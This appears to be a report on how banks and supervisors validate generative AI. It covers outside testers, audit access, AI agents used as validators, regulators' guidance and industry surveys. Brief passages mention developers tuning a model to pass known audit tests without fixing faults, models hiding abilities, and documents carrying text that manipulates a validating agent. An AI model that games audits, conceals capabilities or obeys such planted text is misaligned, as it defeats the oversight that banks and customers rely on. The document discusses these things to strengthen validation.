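Singapore's pilot is closer to the bank's situation, because the testers examined whole applications, nearly all of them already in use, some by a limited group. AI Verify Foundation required each application's tester to be someone other than the organisation that had built or deployed it. This made the testers independent of the builders, but they were less independent of the business, because each deployer decided which risks mattered most, and some deployers and testers chose each other.

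The organisers did not ask for the test results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but the pilot can't show how often outside testers found faults that a company had missed. One practical lesson from it is that a company should give outside testers the application's records as well as a chat window.

According to the OECD, Singapore turned the pilot into a permanent programme in July 2025, and one of its purposes is to connect testing firms with potential customers. Such firms have some of the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat. Participants in the pilot asked for common standards and accreditation, which would help buyers recognise competent testers. But accreditation alone would not keep testers honest. Gujarat's auditors needed a certificate that they had to renew every two years and could lose for false reporting, yet 29 percent of their readings were false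 passes.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors with only black-box access may reach the wrong conclusion. Such auditors can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows which tests they use can also correct the model's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying fault.

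With white-box access, auditors can use the model's internal calculations to search for failures more efficiently. They can also train a copy of the model further to see whether it has harmful abilities it normally doesn't show. Casper and colleagues add a category, outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system. METR used this kind of access when it asked how Anthropic had trained its model. To protect trade secrets, a developer can let auditors run their analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or have them work in a secure room under a legal agreement.

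*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it shows how the actual system behaves, works for any kind of model and carries less risk of leaks. The two positions are compatible, because the access a reviewer needs depends on the claim being tested. The bank's validators need the whole application and its records, but not the vendor's weights, to test whether the assistant quotes the right fees. They would need much more than chat access to test whether the model hides an ability. The bank would probably benefit most from requesting the vendor's list of known weaknesses and its full test results.

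Vendors decide how much outside review and testing to allow. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in 2026 that Anthropic had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested Mythos 5. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an external review of the company's risk reports, but thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

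An outside reviewer can help show when a company's secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic withheld five passages from the public version of its Opus 4.6 report, mostly to protect intellectual property. METR read all five and judged that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to rely only on Anthropic's own justification for withholding the passages.

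### Using an AI agent as a validator

An AI agent could read a developer's documents, run tests and draft findings far faster than a person, but a bank needs a fair comparison to find out whether it does this well. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) points out in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* that comparing an agent with manual work credits the agent with improvements that ordinary software could have made.

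Suppose the bank plants 50 wrong fees and deadlines in test replies. People reading the replies find 30 of them. A simple program that compares each figure with the bank's documents finds 40, and the program and an agent together find 43. If the bank compares this last result only with the manual one, the agent seems to have found 13 more errors, but the program alone accounts for 10 of those.

Ahmadi Achachlouei therefore compares the automated workflow with and without an agent, and credits the agent only with faults that the workflow alone did not report. He built six versions of an artificial credit-scoring model with five faults among them. The automated tests reported three. In one of the other two, the model predicted 20 defaults in a group of borrowers that had 45, although the developer's note called the model's accuracy acceptable.

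He then scored five scripted sets of responses. One repeated whatever the automated tests had reported, another asked for more evidence in every case, a third also reported harmless differences as faults, and a fourth accepted everything the developer wrote. Each of these four found three of the five faults by the usual measure, but by the stricter measure none found either of the two that mattered. The method also counts false alarms, unnecessary requests and false statements by the developer that the agent accepts, and these counts distinguish the four.

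If an agent finds something that an ordinary test could catch, the bank should add that test to the automated workflow. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added a test comparing predicted with actual defaults for each group, the number of faults found by the script that only repeated test reports rose from three to four by the usual measure, although nobody had changed the script.

The study has not yet tested a real agent, so it shows how to measure what an agent contributes but not whether it contributes anything. The proposed trial would use 12 independent sets of cases. Even if an agent made no serious mistake in any of them, its failure rate could be as high as 22 percent. The agent would also have to pay for itself. If it cost 100,000 dollars to set up and 100 dollars per validation, and staff time cost 150 dollars an hour, a bank that did 20 validations would need to save 34 hours of staff time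 on each.

Even a capable agent might not be independent. Like an AI judge, it may share the assistant's blind spots, and if both run on the same vendor's model, that vendor has an interest in the result. The developer's documents could also contain text that manipulates the agent, so Ahmadi Achachlouei would have the agent treat them as evidence, not as instructions. He would not let an agent skip a required test or approve a model, because those decisions belong to people who can be held accountable for them.

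### The case for insiders

The people who built a system know where its weak points are and can test an idea the same day. The researchers whose concerns preceded the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, worked for OpenAI. Outsiders have to learn the system first and may spend days on a concern that an insider could resolve in one sentence. METR withdrew several objections after Anthropic privately gave it an explanation, and said it lacked the expertise to judge whether AI research would be automated before riskier fields such as biology.

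The DeepMind review partly supports this view. Google DeepMind's own team had already identified about half of the specific doubts that the reviewers listed, but had not estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable. The outsiders' most important additions were basic questions, such as what counts as severe harm and where the system ends. People who work on a system every day may stop asking such questions because they think they know the answers.

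A bank can therefore leave most of the fault-finding to its developers and validators and use outsiders sparingly. The DeepMind reviewers, especially the more experienced ones, noted many of their main concerns on first reading, so an experienced outsider may need only a few days to find an undefined term or a missing step in the validators' opinion on the assistant.

A review as long as DeepMind's would be hard to justify for questions about fees. If errors were at the bank's limit and cost 10 dollars each on average, 45,000 fee conversations would lead to losses of about 450 dollars a month, far less than the cost of four person-months of expert work. A leak of customers' data or an unauthorised payment could cost much more, so the bank should have outside testers concentrate on the barriers that prevent leaks and unauthorised payments.

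## Whether generative AI can be validated: banks and supervisors

Many banks have decided not to validate some of the generative AI they use. When they gave employees Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant built on OpenAI's models, most of them classed it as a productivity tool rather than a model, according to Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* (2026). At the time, supervisors expected banks to validate models before using them, so classing Copilot as a tool let the banks skip validation.

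The word "most" describes a small sample of 13 banks that Risk.net, a trade publication for risk managers, canvassed for Xiao's April 2026 feature. Only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default. The other 11, including Citi and JP Morgan, took a flexible approach based on the level of risk, so some of them may well validate their riskier applications.

Validating only the riskiest applications takes far fewer people than validating all of them, but a bank may miss dangerous applications that it rated wrongly. Suppose a bank has 400 generative AI applications, 20 of which could do serious harm, and a full validation takes 200 hours. Validating everything would take 80,000 hours, or 40 people working for a year. Validating only the dangerous 20 would take two people. But if the bank mistakenly rates 1 in 10 of the dangerous applications as harmless, two of them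 would never reach a validator. Validators could spend two hours checking each of the 400 ratings, which would add 800 hours and probably catch some of these mistakes.

### The case against validating a foundation model

An AI head at a large global bank told Risk.net that Copilot should not be validated. "You cannot validate a foundation model," the person said, but added that other banks were free to try. Part of the argument is that a model is hard to back-test or assess for conceptual soundness when its weights are hidden and its answers vary.

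The range of possible uses makes validation harder still. Suppose employees use Copilot for 200 kinds of task, and the bank wants to show that it fails less than 1 time in 100 on each. By the rule of three, that takes about 300 outputs without a failure for each task, or 60,000 in all. At five minutes per output, one person would need two and a half years to judge them, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. Employees would also find uses the bank had not tested, and might trust Copilot more for those because they had heard that the bank had validated it.

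The productivity label also has some basis in the official wording. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", and a meeting summary isn't a quantitative estimate. SR 11-7, which SR 26-2 replaced, used the same phrase.

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, argued that applying the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, to generative AI had delayed new or updated tools by up to nine months, PYMNTS reported. It wanted regulators to say that productivity assistants, among other uses, need not meet the requirements for models. In April 2025 it called for the guidance to be repealed. Senior model risk executives at US banks opposed repeal because they wanted consistent supervision, according to Risk.net's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say 'no'*. Both sides had an interest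 in the outcome, since the institute's members wanted faster approvals and the executives drew much of their authority from the guidance.

The productivity label is weak because it describes only how a bank expects employees to use a tool. An employee who uses Copilot to draft an email can also ask it to summarise a loan application. If a loan officer relies on a summary that omits a debt, the omission could affect who gets credit, even though the bank still classifies Copilot as a productivity tool. A bank that doesn't validate Copilot therefore has to specify which uses it forbids and check whether employees comply.

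### Sharma's proposal

Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, wants banks to classify both the generative AI system and each application built on it as models, and to validate them formally before use. *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* (Sharma, 2026) sets out six pillars of governance, based on NIST's AI risk framework and an established framework for companies' internal controls.

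Sharma concedes that foundation models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense, which he told Risk.net "is not in dispute". He also accepts that validators can't examine a generative application as exhaustively as a deterministic model, which always gives the same output for the same input. He would therefore add other controls, including a library of approved prompts and human review, which he calls "the single most important control" against invented facts.

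He argues for validating anyway mainly because it shows where those other controls are needed. If validators find that the customer-service assistant makes most of its errors in disputes, the bank can have employees approve only those replies instead of spreading its reviewers over all of them. Classifying the application as a model also brings it into an existing process in which somebody owns each model and somebody else has to challenge it.

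The published evidence for the proposal is thin. In a pilot on 100 excerpts from public financial documents, Sharma's controls reduced the rate of hallucinations (invented facts) from 14.2 to 3.1 percent. Since 14.2 percent of 100 excerpts isn't a whole number, the rate must be based on something else, such as statements or repeated runs. If several came from the same excerpt, they were not independent, and the improvement is less certain than the count suggests. The pilot also used a fixed version of GPT-4 from June 2023, which much better models have since replaced. The results are evidence that a package of controls can reduce errors, but they don't show that formal validation was the part that helped. Sharma also says he based the recommendation to validate on "real-time testing", but he withheld the results for confidentiality.

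His extra controls suit tools for employees better than a service for customers. A bank can give its analysts 50 tested prompts for summarising company accounts and tell them to use no others, but it can't give customers a list of approved questions. Having a person approve every reply would also be expensive because the assistant sends so many.

At least one bank, Commerzbank, has nevertheless validated a customer assistant, Ava, which answers private customers in its mobile app. In *Model validation of a generative-artificial-intelligence-based avatar for customer support in banking*, Gerhard, Gombert and colleagues write that traditional validation approaches fall short for generative AI. They describe how the bank instead uses testing, scenario assessment, real-time monitoring and human oversight. They assign the independent validation of such assistants to model risk managers.

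Ava is close in size to the invented assistant. In an interview with the consultancy Horváth, Commerzbank's Christiane Vorspel said that Ava handles over 30,000 inquiries a month and resolves more than 70 percent of them without help. That percentage measures usefulness rather than accuracy, since a customer who accepts a wrong deadline and closes the app may be counted as having had their question resolved. At that volume, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 30 wrong answers a month, which would hardly affect the resolution rate.

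### Where the two sides differ

Sharma and the AI head reach different conclusions, but neither thinks a bank can validate a foundation model the way it validates a credit model. They disagree partly about what the bank should validate. The consultancy iason (2026) points out that prompts and search indexes also shape an application's behaviour. The bank can test both. The AI head's objection is weak for an application with a narrow stated use, such as answering questions about card fees, because nobody has to test everything the foundation model could do.

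Copilot is harder to validate because the application has no single narrow use. A bank could instead validate particular tasks. For example, one team might use Copilot every month to sort 2,000 customer complaints by subject, and managers might use the totals to decide which problems to fix. That task has a stated use, a known range of inputs and answers that a person can check, so validators could test it in a few days. The bank could leave casual drafting unvalidated, provided the employee who sends the text takes responsibility for it.

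The other disagreement is whether partial evidence should be called validation. Someone who refuses the name may reasonably worry, as Oreskes and her colleagues did about computer models in the earth sciences, that people will take "validated" to mean the matter is settled. But the official definition is more modest. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC say that validation includes assessing a model's reliability and limitations, and that "material model risk can remain" even after rigorous work. They also accept that validators may find it more practical to compare a model with others than to examine its theory. Credit models count as validated under this definition even though their record of outcomes is also incomplete.

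So partial evidence can count as validation. But the definition doesn't set how much evidence is enough, and a bank could call an afternoon of trying out prompts validation. A validator can avoid this problem by reporting the intended use, the highest failure rate the evidence allows and what nobody tested. A manager who reads that the assistant could be wrong in up to 28 fee conversations a month is unlikely to assume that a validated assistant is always correct.

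The choice of name also affects who does the work. Risk.net's *Banks split over AI risk management* describes one camp that treats AI as a model risk for specialist teams and another that treats it as an enterprise-wide risk for senior leaders to oversee. The second camp has a point, because many of the harms from generative AI, such as leaked data or dependence on one vendor, have little to do with model accuracy. But a committee of senior leaders will rarely read 3,000 test conversations, so if a bank takes an application out of the model inventory, someone else has to read them and have the authority to stop a launch.

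Cruz (2026) writes in *Editor's Letter*, in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, that banks are using "good old model risk management" for AI and that this is "clearly insufficient". The description of what banks do fits Bank of America and Goldman Sachs better than the banks that exempted Copilot. The criticism is compatible with Sharma's view, since he would also use other controls alongside validation.

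### What US supervisors ask for

The federal agencies have not taken a position on whether generative AI can be validated. They excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 in a footnote because they consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving". The same footnote leaves each bank responsible for choosing suitable controls for any system outside the guidance.

The agencies also did not need the exclusion to let banks move quickly. SR 26-2 allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, if the bank explains the model's limitations to the people concerned and considers restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A bank could have released Copilot on those terms.

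The change left banks unsure what to do. A model risk executive quoted in Risk.net's *Hopes, fears and 'mass confusion'* (2026) said "nobody knows what to do". Two opinion articles in American Banker warned against reading the exclusion as permission. Stanley's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) argued that banks still have to face the risks even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicted that examiners would keep asking how a bank tests its generative AI and who challenges it. By June 2026 regulators had begun asking about banks' use of AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

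When the agencies issued SR 26-2 in April, they said they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future". OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the request as covering model risk in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. By early December it did not appear to have been published. The request matters because supervisors often let banks develop their own methods and then write the better ones into guidance, as they did with SR 11-7. If they do so again, they may come to expect every bank to follow the practices that Bank of America and Goldman Sachs chose.

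The OCC's framework of November 2026 is the closest thing to a federal position on testing these systems. The OCC tells its examiners that uses with more serious consequences may warrant tighter limits on what a system can do on its own, closer human oversight and "more independent validation". The seriousness depends on the harm a failure could do, not on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees with drafts.

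By this reasoning, a bank could let employees check the emails Copilot drafts for them, have its own validators test the fee assistant, and bring in outsiders before it let the assistant move money. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may also adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its work to how fast a system changes, how much its outputs vary and how far the bank relies on a vendor. A bank that rents a frequently updated model could use this provision to justify testing more often or doing a lighter test each time.

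The framework sets no requirements. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't even expect banks to assess themselves against it. A sensible bank will probably read it anyway, because it shows what an examiner may ask. But a bank that rates a dangerous application as low-risk breaks no rule in the framework, so correcting the rating depends largely on whether the examiner questions it.

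State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had left agentic AI out of their guidance that year (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

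### Supervisors in other countries

Supervisors in Britain and Canada define models more broadly, which brings generative AI closer to their ordinary validation rules. In 2023, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published principles (SS1/23) that count a system as a model even if its output is qualitative, so a bank can't exempt an assistant merely because it produces text. The principles also call for independent validation in proportion to risk. Moody's says in *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking* that SS1/23 has helped bring more AI tools under formal model governance. In September 2025, Canada's bank supervisor published a guideline, which takes effect in May 2027, that includes AI methods in its definition of a model and asks for an independent review before use.

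Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines in November 2025 that explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. It asks for testing in proportion to the risk.

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems by their use rather than by whether they meet a definition of a model. A customer-service assistant is not on its list of high-risk uses, so the bank's main duty under the Act would be to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are on the list, but the Act generally lets the providers of these systems check their own compliance without an outside assessor. It therefore requires less independence here than the British and Canadian texts do.

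None of these texts sets an acceptable failure rate for generative AI or a sufficient number of test conversations. Practice could still differ for a bank that operates in both London and New York, because the argument that kept Copilot out of the model inventory in New York would be harder to make in London. *Model risk managers see growing regulatory divergence* (2026) reports that most banks in a Risk.net survey expected supervisors' scrutiny of model risk to ease in the United States and tighten in Europe.

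### Surveys of what banks do

That survey, Risk.net's own, covered 44 banks in 2026 and is the most detailed recent source on practice. Almost one-third had partly automated their testing of generative AI, and few let an AI judge approve a system without a person, according to Risk.net's *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*. Risk.net's *Model Risk* overview adds that most had set up committees to govern AI, though responsibility was often fragmented, and that model risk teams were taking on more AI work without more resources.

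The more worrying answers concern the controls that both sides of the dispute rely on. A bank that doesn't validate an application can say that it monitors its use, and Sharma puts human review first among his controls. Yet only one respondent, a specialist European lender, said it reviewed a complete record of prompts and outputs. WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* reports that roughly half kept logs but used them mainly for audits or after something had gone wrong, and that about a third kept none. Without logs, a bank that discovers a wrong answer can't find the other customers who received it.

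Banks do little to check human review either. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one in five formally measured whether it worked. Those that did were four of the six global systemically important banks that answered and two smaller challenger banks. If six banks are one in five, about 30 answered the question. Even if those 30 were a random sample, the true share could be from 8 to 39 percent. The sample was probably not random, since banks that measure their human review have more reason to take part.

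Counting banks can also mislead, because banks differ widely in how many models they have. Some teams in the survey managed as few as 25 to 74 models, while one large US bank had between 2,500 and 4,999. A small lender with two chatbots and no logs counts as much in the results as a bank with hundreds of applications, so "a third of banks" could have far more or far less than a third of the systems in use.

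Banks' answers are more favorable when the question is vague. Risk.net and Moody's, which sells software for managing models, surveyed 79 model risk leaders in January and February 2026. Fifty-eight percent in retail banking, 52 percent in commercial banking and 67 percent in investment banking described their governance as mature. But in the 44-bank survey, many banks had no documented plan for the failure of their most important models. The samples differ, so the findings don't contradict each other, but they suggest that people who call their governance mature may not have such a plan in mind. The respondents were also rating their own departments.

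Another survey, by the compliance software company Wolters Kluwer, found that 36.1 percent of banking professionals named model governance and validation as the top barrier to expanding AI safely. This was the most common answer, according to EMARKETER's *Banks' AI adoption is moving faster than their guardrails*. The result is hard to interpret, because managers who think validators take too long would choose the same answer as managers who think the bank has too few of them. Only 22.9 percent picked model governance and validation as the control that most urgently needed strengthening, fewer than picked fairness or monitoring.

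Surveys like these record what banks say they do, and a bank that says it validates generative AI could mean three months of testing or a signed form. SR 11-7's test of influence, whether banks changed models after validation, would be better evidence. An examiner could ask each bank for a list of the last ten generative AI applications its validators reviewed, the test reports, and what the bank changed, delayed or stopped as a result. If none of the ten reviews led to a change, delay or stop, the examiner would have reason to doubt the validation.
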